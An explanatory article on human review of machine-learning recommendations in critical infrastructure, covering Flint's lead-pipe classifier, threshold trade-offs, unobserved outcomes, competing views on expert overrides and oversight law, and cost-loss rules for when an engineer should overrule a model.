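# Human review of machine-learning recommendations in critical infrastructure

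## From a classifier's score to a costly action

Human review of machine-learning recommendations means that a person checks what a statistical model proposes before an organisation acts on it. In critical infrastructure the model is often a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to assign each new one to a category, such as pipes that are probably lead or engines that will probably fail within the month. The reviewer is the engineer, technician, operator or official who can accept the proposal or change it. Both the model and the reviewer can be wrong, and as a result a crew may dig up a street unnecessarily or a hazard may stay in place.

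A 2001 American act, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health and safety. A 2024 presidential memorandum, *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, keeps nearly the same definition. Power grids, water systems and transport networks all meet it.

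Three kinds of decision matter most here. Water utilities choose which pipes to excavate. Fleet and plant operators choose which vehicles and machines to take out of service for repair. Grid operators decide whether to act on a warning, for instance by rerouting power away from a line close to overload. An engineer can take weeks to review a list of pipes, while a grid operator may have only minutes to respond to a warning.

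### One pipe, from record to trench

A service line is the pipe that joins a house to the water main. It lies underground, and its records are often missing or wrong. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) built a classifier for these lines in Flint, Michigan, and *ActiveRemediation* describes each step and its price.

The process starts with the age, value and location of the house, water test results, the city's old record of the pipe material, and any inspection of the stretch of pipe that enters the basement. The classifier is a large set of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions. The team trained it on houses where somebody had already seen the pipe. Its score is the estimated probability that some part of the line is hazardous. A second statistical layer adjusts the scores for location and pulls the estimates for precincts with few observations towards the citywide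 pattern.

A score becomes a recommendation only when someone sets a threshold, the level above which the system proposes action. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, describes the same two steps for equipment failure. The model assigns a probability to each outcome and then sorts the case into a category. A threshold can also be a position in a ranking. Abernethy and colleagues classed the homes with the top 81% of scores as hazardous, and they set the share that high because most of the lines that crews had uncovered were hazardous. The budget sets the threshold when crews start with the highest score and work down until the money runs out.

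A person then reviews the recommendation. The reviewer may hold private information, meaning facts that the model lacks. For example, a foreman may remember replacing that line in the 1990s, or know that the street is due for repaving in spring. If the reviewer approves the recommendation, a crew carries it out. In Flint, a full replacement cost about $5,000, and an excavation that turned up harmless copper wasted about $2,500. A hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out, could dig a small hole for as little as $250. The crew's findings go back into the data and change the scores for the remaining houses.

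### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A false alarm is a recommendation to act where no fault exists. A miss is a fault for which the system recommended no action. The hit rate is the share of actions that find a fault. The table illustrates all three with 1,000 imaginary pipes, 100 of them faulty, assuming crews follow every recommendation.

| Threshold | Digs recommended | Faults found | False alarms | Misses | Sound pipes left alone | Hit rate |
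|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 895 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 875 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 160 | 93 | 67 | 7 | 833 | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds 30 more faults but adds 20 needless digs. Lowering it again, to 0.2, finds only 18 more faults and adds another 42 needless digs, which would cost $105,000 at Flint's prices. The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

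The hit rate alone can mislead. It is highest in the top row, where more than half of the faulty pipes stay in the ground. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide when faults are rare, because a system that never recommended anything would be correct for 900 of these 1,000 pipes.

Choosing the threshold is a practical headache as well as a theoretical one. Fort Worth, Texas, uses a failure model to prioritise maintenance of its storm drains, of which it inspects about 40 miles a year. Stahl (2024), in *The Future of AI in Asset Management*, lists the choice of failure threshold among three difficulties the city had to overcome. (Stahl works for Halff, the firm that supplies the model.)

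Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information, which a reviewer may be able to provide. At the middle threshold in the table, one in four recommended digs is a mistake, so a knowledgeable engineer reading that list has a fair chance of spotting some. Mistakes are harder to find among the 900 pipes that the system passed over, because only one in 36 is faulty.

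### What a reviewer can change

Faced with a recommendation, or a list of them, a reviewer has several options:

- Accept it as it stands.
- Cancel it, so that the crew stays away from a pipe the model flagged.
- Add a case that the model passed over.
- Reorder the list, so that some cases come sooner and others wait.
- Order an inspection first, and let the result decide.
- Change the threshold, which alters many recommendations at once.
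- Set the whole model aside and choose cases some other way.

Every option except accepting the recommendation unchanged is an amendment. An override is an amendment that reverses the recommendation, such as cancelling a dig or adding one. The distinction is not always clear, because moving a pipe down the list can have the same effect as cancelling its dig. If the budget covers 80 digs and the reviewer moves a pipe from 10th place to 95th, that pipe will not be dug up this year.

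Inspection deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a reviewer who can order one does not have to judge correctly from the score alone. Abernethy and colleagues calculated costs for 1,000 home visits in which 230 lines turn out to be safe. Digging at every home without checking first costs $5,747 for each hazardous line replaced. Inspecting every home with a hydrovac first lowers that to $5,325, even though most of the inspections only confirm that the crew has to come back. The hydrovac cannot get through pavement, and its engineers estimate that 20% to 25% of attempts fail.

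Abandoning a model is a different kind of decision from amending its recommendations case by case. A reviewer amends a recommendation because of something they know or suspect about one asset, and the model goes on scoring the others. An organisation, often through its managers or elected officials, may abandon a model for reasons that have little to do with any particular pipe, such as cost, politics, a contractor's convenience or loss of trust. Flint, for example, set aside its model's ranking of lead pipes. Such episodes are evidence of how institutions treat models, but much weaker evidence of whether an engineer can pick the wrong recommendations out of a list.

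### Outcomes that nobody observes

To judge the model or the reviewer, a utility needs to know the true state of each pipe, which it mostly learns only by digging. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

If the reviewer cancels 20 of the 100 digs recommended in the middle row of the table, and crews dig the other 80 and find 65 faults, the model's hit rate on its full list is between 65%, if all 20 cancelled pipes were sound, and 85%, if all 20 were faulty. The reviewer may have avoided 20 needless digs, left 20 hazards in place, or done some of each. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in small-business lending. When loan officers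 turned down an applicant whom the software would have approved, there was no loan, and so no repayment record to show who had been right.

When a reviewer adds a pipe, the crew digs and everyone sees the result, whereas cancelling a dig usually leaves no evidence of whether the decision was right. A neglected water main may eventually burst and reveal the mistake, but a lead service line can carry water for decades without anyone noticing.

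If an operator reroutes power after an overload warning and no overload follows, the operator can't tell from the outcome whether the warning was false or the rerouting worked. An operator who ignores the warning soon finds out whether it was correct. Preventive repairs have a milder version of this problem. A workshop can take apart the part it replaced and look for wear, but nobody can know when that part would have failed.

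Missing outcomes also distort the next model. De-Arteaga (2018) explains this using probabilities. If *X* is the recorded data about a case, *Y* = 1 means a real fault and *D* = 1 means a human decided to act, then the utility wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of a fault given the data. A model trained only on cases where people acted estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of a fault given the data *and* given that somebody already suspected one. These probabilities can differ greatly. The early excavations in Flint were, as Abernethy and colleagues put it, "cherry-picked homes", concentrated in three neighbourhoods, so they provided little information about the rest of the city. This was a major reason for using the hydrovac, which made it affordable to check homes that nobody had reason to suspect.

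A randomised trial avoids part of the problem. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that can be adapted to pipes roughly as follows. Researchers split the pipes at random into two equal groups and show reviewers the model's output for only one group. Both groups contain about the same number of faults, so if the reviewers with the model find ten more, they also miss about ten fewer, even though nobody knows how many faults were missed in either group. Crews can count the needless digs directly. The trial therefore allows a fair comparison of reviewers with and without the model, but it gives only a range for how the model would perform alone.

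The method assumes that the outcome of one case does not depend on decisions about the others. That seems reasonable for service lines but doubtful for a power grid, where switching one line changes the load on neighbouring lines.

### How widely infrastructure operators use such tools

In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write that critical infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for core operations. They expect this to leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time. The available statistics fit the first claim loosely, mainly because they measure something broader.

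In the European Union, 34% of electricity and utilities companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of all companies, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The share in transport and storage was generally below 12%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses, and 37% of those with 250 or more employees, were using AI in early May 2026, but gives no separate figure for utilities. These figures count any use of AI, including a water company's use of a chatbot to draft press releases. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American adopters most often use AI for sales and marketing (52% of them), and that production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common uses.

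In a 2026 survey of American utilities by the consultancy Deloitte, between 35% and 52% of respondents had deployed AI for infrastructure maintenance, depending on the use. Asset inspection, condition monitoring and early fault detection were among the most common applications. The respondents were executives from 60 investor-owned utilities, according to a trade-press summary, T&D World's *Deloitte*, so the figures exclude municipal systems. A "deployed" tool might cover every transformer or just one district.

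Control rooms appear to be further behind. In August 2025 ERCOT listed two current uses of machine learning, a forecasting tool and a detector of anomalies in market prices, and a longer section covered potential uses. In March 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, demonstrated an assistant that sorts grid alarms. According to the slides for EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), the assistant had recently gained "Basic Suggested Actions". Parts of it were still labelled "early stage".

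Water utilities are adopting AI with few written rules. In the American Water Works Association (AWWA) survey for its 2026 industry report, 49% of respondents said they had no policy governing AI use. Where no policy exists, there is probably no written rule on who may overrule a model or on what grounds.

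## Four views of what expert review is worth

A utility writing a rule for expert review would find little agreement on what it should say. Many officials and vendors want experts to keep the power to override a model, because experts have information that the model lacks. Some researchers reply that overrides add more error than information, so organisations should limit them. Critics of oversight laws argue that a compulsory human check gives false assurance, because people cannot do what the laws require. Others, including the European Union's data protection supervisor, think that review can work if it is designed and tested for the task.

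Most of the cases in this dispute come from courts, police forces and welfare offices. Infrastructure such as pipes and power lines comes up mainly in official guidance.

### Experts know things that the model does not

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies from seven countries argue that a person should be involved in critical decisions because operators supply context and can detect a model's errors. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as opening a dam's gates or pumping wastewater. The agencies advise training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, including voltage readings,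 vibration sensors and their own senses. For example, a technician might hear a bearing grinding when the model receives only temperature data.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn of drift, a loss of accuracy when new data no longer resemble the data the model learned from. A change in the plant can cause it. An engineer who knows that a crew replaced the pump last week can disregard a score calculated from the old pump's history. The agencies add that rare safety-related cases are hard to capture in data, and that recording them takes an operator's expertise.

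Public bodies and vendors defend overrides in similar terms. Green (2022) quotes several of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Northpointe developed COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The company acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and wrote that staff should "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk as appropriate". Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect, stressed that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions".

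Some defenders of expert review also give a reason that concerns fairness more than accuracy. They argue that no rule fits every case, and that a person affected by an official decision is entitled to have someone consider their circumstances. If the decision is about a water pipe, the household that drinks from it might be entitled to that consideration.

This view requires the expert only to know a decisive fact about some cases and to recognise which cases those are. The expert may still predict worse than the model on average. The view's weakness is that few measurements support it. The agencies list the benefits of human involvement but give no figures for how many errors operators catch, and a vendor under public criticism has an obvious interest in pointing to the human who can correct its product.

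### Overrides add more error than information

Organisations usually adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff do. If it does, the model is more likely to be right when it disagrees with a reviewer who has no extra information. At the middle threshold in the earlier table, the model recommends 100 digs, 75 of which would find a fault. A reviewer who cancelled 20 of them at random would avoid about five needless digs and leave about 15 faulty pipes in the ground.

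Lisanne Bainbridge raised a related problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system is working. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

Much of the field evidence comes from American criminal courts. Green cites studies, including Stevenson and Doleac (2021), that found judges frequently detain defendants despite recommendations to release them. Several of the studies he cites also found that judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. He reports that in experiments, too, people are typically wrong when they depart from an algorithm's advice.

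In the court evidence, a higher detention rate shows that judges departed from the tool's advice, but not that they predicted worse. A judge may care more about one kind of error, and detaining defendants hides what they would have done if released, just as cancelling a dig hides what it would have uncovered. Treating defendants with the same score differently is much harder to defend. In favor of human review, De-Arteaga and colleagues found in a 2020 evaluation that Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

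People who accept this argument can keep overrides but make them harder, for example by requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval, as Allegheny County does. Green would rely primarily or solely on the algorithm where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. He warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make decisions worse.

By that test, infrastructure decisions often have two parts. One is a prediction, such as whether a service line contains lead, and it may be right to let a well-tested model decide that unless somebody has seen the pipe. The other is a choice, such as which street to dig up first, which also involves traffic, school terms and fairness between neighbourhoods. A lead classifier doesn't predict any of these.

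### What the rules ask of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider, roughly the company that develops or sells the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

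- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These requirements oblige the provider to make an override possible, but set no standard for how often the reviewer's overrides must be right. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can use the manual to warn about over-reliance, but the utility decides how many alerts each operator handles in a shift.

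The Act's infrastructure category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component, which now includes any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or quality control do not qualify.

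The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the infrastructure category as "a narrow gateway", and the examples on the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page support that description. The category excludes a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance, because separate safety systems keep working without it. It also excludes a system that warns a grid control room of an impending outage. It includes a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and anomaly detection that supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. A classifier that ranks service lines for excavation would probably fall outside the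 category.

The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is incomplete. It correctly notes that a false warning does not cause an outage, but it does not discuss operators who stop looking for trouble because the system has issued no warnings. The boundary of the high-risk class is also unclear. One example excludes a grid-anomaly detector whose findings a human operator checks, but that detector sounds very much like the one the Commission includes. Having a human check the findings therefore helps exempt a system from the article that would require the check to be effective.

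Article 14 does not yet apply. The amending regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. A high-risk system already in service by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

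The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is not legally binding, but it covers the maintenance tools that the Commission leaves out. When a system only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting those recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They are more cautious about systems that directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it, and they suggest limiting such control when no human is in the loop. They also ask operators to learn how many false alarms and misses to expect, keep their manual skills, and log the AI's decisions. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

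The agencies include a fictional business case for a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. None of these measures would show whether the maintenance staff were catching the model's mistakes.

### Oversight as false assurance

Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He defines oversight as a person's judgment when the algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Twenty-three of the documents are passed or proposed laws, eight are official guidance, and ten concern American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He found them through searches, academic literature and news reports, so the counts describe only his collection. He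 sorted the documents by their main requirement or recommendation.

| What the policy does | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human approval is enough to escape the restriction |
| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | People follow wrong recommendations and override right ones |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines the term, and its usual components rarely help |

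Together, the objections in the table make up the first of the two flaws he finds, which is that the policies lack empirical support. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains the best-known restriction on solely automated decisions, but an agency can get around such a restriction by having an employee rubber-stamp the output. Many such laws also let people request a human review after the decision, but that puts the burden on those already harmed, many of whom don't know they can ask.

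In his account, letting reviewers reject a system's recommendations works little better. Police officers in London were free to reject the matches that a live facial recognition system proposed, but they judged the matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

Policies that call for meaningful input try to prevent rubber-stamping. They generally expect the reviewer to have authority to disagree, to understand the algorithm, and to weigh all the relevant information. Green answers that judges already have the authority to disagree and often use it badly. Explanations can increase trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

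The second flaw is that, if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a poor algorithm look safe to adopt and shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the tool to the employees who operate it. His main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a tool that is not allowed to change any is useless.

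He applies the same reasoning to overrides in general. If an agency expects its staff to correct an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. If the algorithm ignores something important, the agency should add it or, if that is impossible, stop using the algorithm.

Green expects better design to improve human oversight somewhat but doubts that it can fix the problem fully, for several reasons. Judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. Policies require both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion, without saying which should take priority when they conflict. And even a perfect reviewer would only correct errors, which does nothing about an algorithm that is unjust when it works as intended.

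He therefore proposes to shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first write a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If the plan includes human oversight, the agency would also need evidence that people can provide it. Developers would run laboratory experiments on laypeople, then experiments with practitioners, and keep monitoring after adoption. None of the policies he surveyed requires such testing of people and algorithm together.

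The second stage is public approval. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a city department must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. Under a similar rule, a municipal water department would have to show the council that its engineers improve on the pipe classifier before offering their review as a safeguard.

Some of these arguments apply to infrastructure better than others. The concern about unjust algorithms hardly applies to a model of bearing wear, although it matters when a model decides which neighbourhood gets new pipes first. The claim that checking a prediction is harder than making one depends on the checker having the same information as the model. A foreman who remembers replacing the line can check the prediction with that fact alone. The laboratory tests cannot show what such private information is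 worth, because the laypeople reading the case files had none. Even practitioners may have little to add when the cases come from another district.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar doubts by a different route. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published on 23 September of that year, lists twelve common assumptions that it considers flawed:

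- About the technology: that systems will operate only in the conditions their designers planned for, and that they will hand unusual cases to a human.
- About people and systems together: that automation does not influence human judgment; that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it; that operators have the authority to decide; that humans and machines combined work better; that operators have adequate means of overriding; that transparency and explanations improve oversight; and that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.
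- About people: that operators know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that their intentions fit the role.

Each assumption comes with a case, and some of the more useful cases are about management. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could officially override it, but had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that favoured volume over accuracy.

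These cases show how an organisation can make review useless. They are weaker evidence of what competent staff would have achieved with enough time and real authority. The doubt about explanations conflicts directly with the infrastructure guidance, in which CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage operators to ask for clear accounts of how a system reached its output. But the agencies call it an open question whether explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology.

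### Review designed and tested for the task

The EDPS still treats human oversight as one safeguard among several, and takes from Sterz and colleagues (2024) four conditions that effective oversight must meet. The system must give the reviewer a way to intervene. The reviewer must have the information to understand and evaluate the output, be free to act on that judgment, and intend to do what the role requires.

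People who hold this view think review failed in these cases because of how it was set up, so the failures do not prove that review is hopeless. Poland's advisers lacked freedom to act, and Robodebt's staff had targets that distracted them from their task. The remedy is to supply what was missing. The EDPS places most of this responsibility on organisations, which must give reviewers enough time, decent working conditions and protection from reprisal when they disagree with the system.

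It is easier to give reviewers enough time than to ensure they have good intentions. The EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom saw recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system reduced bias and another did not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair version than the unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests first. A maintenance planner whose bonus depends on keeping buses in service may respond similarly to a recommendation to withdraw one.

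Green is closer to this position than his criticism suggests. He mentions some promising measures, such as having people record their own decision before they see the algorithm's, and his proposal depends on testing reviewers. The disagreement is largely about what to do before the test results are available. Green would presume that oversight fails until an agency proves that it works, whereas Article 14 lets a provider proceed once the means of oversight are in place.

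The case for design also leaves open whether a reviewer who meets all four conditions will catch many errors, because the conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. Only a test can settle this, and for buried pipes that means paying for some excavations that neither the model nor the reviewer recommended.

### Accountability and blame

An organisation could reasonably want a reviewer for accountability, even if the reviewer never improved a prediction. If a crew digs up a street for nothing, a resident may want someone to explain the decision, and people whose street is next may want someone who can still change it. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses an automated system likely to have a high impact on the public. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They recommend assigning roles clearly and keeping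 logs that distinguish the AI's actions from a person's, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

The same arrangement can put the blame on the wrong people. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green recounts that all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who told a television interviewer that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated properly, but senior officials had chosen the tool.

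Blame also affects which amendments reviewers make. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Engineers will have to explain any failure that follows a repair they cancelled, but they can justify a needless repair by citing the model's recommendation. This caution may suit a utility for which a miss is far worse than a false alarm, but it makes a low override rate poor evidence that reviewers agree with the model.

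Holding a reviewer responsible makes sense only if that person had the authority, information and time to decide differently. Without these, the reviewer's signature does little more than identify someone to blame.

### Where the views part

The value of expert review depends largely on whether reviewers have useful information that is missing from the model's data. It is hard to explain why an engineer who sees only the records the model has already used, and who predicts less accurately from them, should correct the model. That objection no longer holds for a pipe the engineer has seen in the trench. Green would rather add the missing facts to the model, which is sensible for a repair log that nobody has typed in but less practical for a noise that a technician heard this morning.

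Information helps only if the reviewer applies it to the right cases. A reviewer who uses local knowledge to correct three bad recommendations but spoils ten good ones on hunches has made the list worse. Supporters of overrides tend to point to the corrections and sceptics to the spoiled recommendations, so a fair test has to count both and weigh them by their consequences.

A reviewer who performs well in a one-day trial may become less attentive after a year in which the model has nearly always been right. Research on automation complacency gives reason to expect this decline. Those who rely on design to keep review effective have to show that their measures still work after reviewers have grown used to them.

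Finally, the views differ in how far they rely on findings from other fields. A utility engineer with a list of pipes has time to think, can order an inspection, and often learns from the crew what they found in the ground, while a judge deciding on bail has none of these advantages. A grid operator responding to an urgent alarm has more in common with a pilot than with either of them, so research on cockpits may be more relevant to control rooms than research on courtrooms is.

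## When overriding a recommendation pays

A repair costs money whether or not the machine was faulty, and a breakdown usually costs much more. An organisation can use these two costs and the probability of a fault to work out when to repair a machine, and a reviewer can use them to work out when to overrule the model. The same calculation gives the value of reviewing every recommendation, which can be negative even if the reviewer is right most of the time.

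### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting prevents if the fault is real, and *p* the probability of a fault. Acting costs *C* for certain. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*/*L*

If a repair costs $2,000 and a breakdown costs $20,000, the threshold for repairing is a 0.10 probability of breakdown. At that probability, nine out of ten repairs are unnecessary on average, but the policy breaks even because ten repairs cost as much as the one breakdown they prevent.

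*Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) credits the rule to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier on protection against bad weather. *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) uses the same ratio for truck repairs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule that a classifier with any number of categories should choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

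A yes-or-no recommendation doesn't show the probability threshold used to make it. Carter assumed that forecasters limited to yes or no would announce bad weather when its probability passed 0.5. That threshold suits a user whose protection costs half as much as the damage, but it is far too high for the owner of the machine above. A reviewer who knows nothing new about the machine can therefore still be right to override a recommendation if whoever set the threshold assumed different costs. If this happens often, changing the threshold takes less work than continuing to override.

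The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, but not everyone has that aim. Carter notes that an operator with limited capital, who fears a run of losses, will protect more often than the rule requires. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculated the difference for a month of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs on one day in 30. He set *C*/*L* at 0.1, which he calls typical for users of weather warnings. The system with the lowest expected loss issued warnings on 8% of the days without the hazard, compared with 23% for the system that best limited unusually large monthly losses. A small water company that could not survive two burst mains in one winter has a similar reason to repair at probabilities below *C*/*L*.

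The rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 8 in every 100 machines scored at 0.08 are faulty. The repair must also always prevent the loss, and *L* must include all losses from the breakdown, such as towing, a replacement vehicle and an annoyed customer. The rule treats the decision as final, but a technician who leaves a truck alone this week can repair it next week, so Harris and Yellen use a more complicated model.

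### One noise and one override

Suppose the model's score for a machine is 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the system recommends no repair. An engineer then hears the machine make a noise that is three times as likely in a faulty machine as in a healthy one.

The engineer can combine the two by converting the score to odds, multiplying by three, and converting back. A probability of 0.08 means odds of 0.08/0.92, or 0.087. Multiplying by three gives odds of 0.261, which convert back to a probability of 0.261/1.261, or about 0.21. At that probability, leaving the machine alone costs about $4,140 on average and the repair costs $2,000, so the engineer should override the recommendation.

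The override is worthwhile because the engineer combines the noise with the model's score. Neither would justify the repair alone. The score is too low, and if one machine in 30 in the fleet is faulty, the same calculation using only the noise gives a 9% chance of a fault, just under the threshold.

The strength of evidence needed for an override depends on how far the score is from the threshold. At a score of 0.08, a sign only 1.3 times as likely in a faulty machine as in a healthy one is enough to justify a repair. To cancel a repair that the model scores at 0.75, the engineer needs evidence 27 times as likely in a healthy machine as in a faulty one. A work order showing that a crew replaced the part last week might be that strong, but an impression that the machine sounds fine almost certainly isn't.

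Experts in other fields appear to have information of this kind. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who had software that estimated each student's academic risk. The advisers logged what they did in 5,269 meetings. The researchers tested whether these actions were still related to students' later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. They estimated that two in three actions were plausibly based on information beyond that data, and the advisers' notes mention money trouble and personal circumstances. The test can only rule expertise out, so passing it does not prove that the advice helped. The advisers learned these things by talking to the students, and an engineer who never leaves the office has no equivalent source.

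### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying by three is correct only if the noise provides information that the model's score doesn't already reflect. If the machine has a vibration sensor and the model has used its readings, the score of 0.08 may already account for whatever is causing the noise. If it does so fully, the probability stays at 0.08, and an engineer who multiplies anyway will spend $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,600.

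Partial overlap is more common and harder to judge. The engineer needs to know how much more likely a faulty machine is to make the noise than a healthy one *with the same sensor readings*. If it is 1.2 times as likely, the probability of a fault rises to only 9.4%, and the machine should stay in service.

Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already takes the key test results into account. In their model, AI advice makes decisions worse when the harm from misusing it exceeds the value of the new information in it.

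In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same team (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) worked out when a better AI makes a person less accurate. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If people give the AI's evidence full weight and ignore the overlap, a more capable AI can lower their accuracy once the overlap passes one half, because they count more evidence twice. The loss in their equations is often small. For example, a person who is right 76% of the time alone falls to about 75% when they double-count an AI that has only half of the evidence they already have. But the equations treat both kinds of error as equally bad, and in maintenance one is often much more expensive than the other.

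Double counting also turned up in an experiment with professionals. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The history improved their diagnoses. The predictions did not on average, although they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The pattern of answers fitted two mistakes best: the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its evidence as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray. (The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior radiologists, as most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

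Giving the AI too little weight partly protects against double counting evidence that the reviewer and the AI share, so correcting only one of these mistakes can make decisions worse. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models, and found that participants gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Full trust would have gained about 2.6 percentage points with the stronger model and almost nothing with the weaker one. Participants and models shared too little evidence in this experiment to show how well people allow for the overlap.

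People also tend to misjudge when to use private information. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. They therefore deferred too much when their information was valuable and too little when it was not, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling them which data the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. Getting them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information cut it by 34%.

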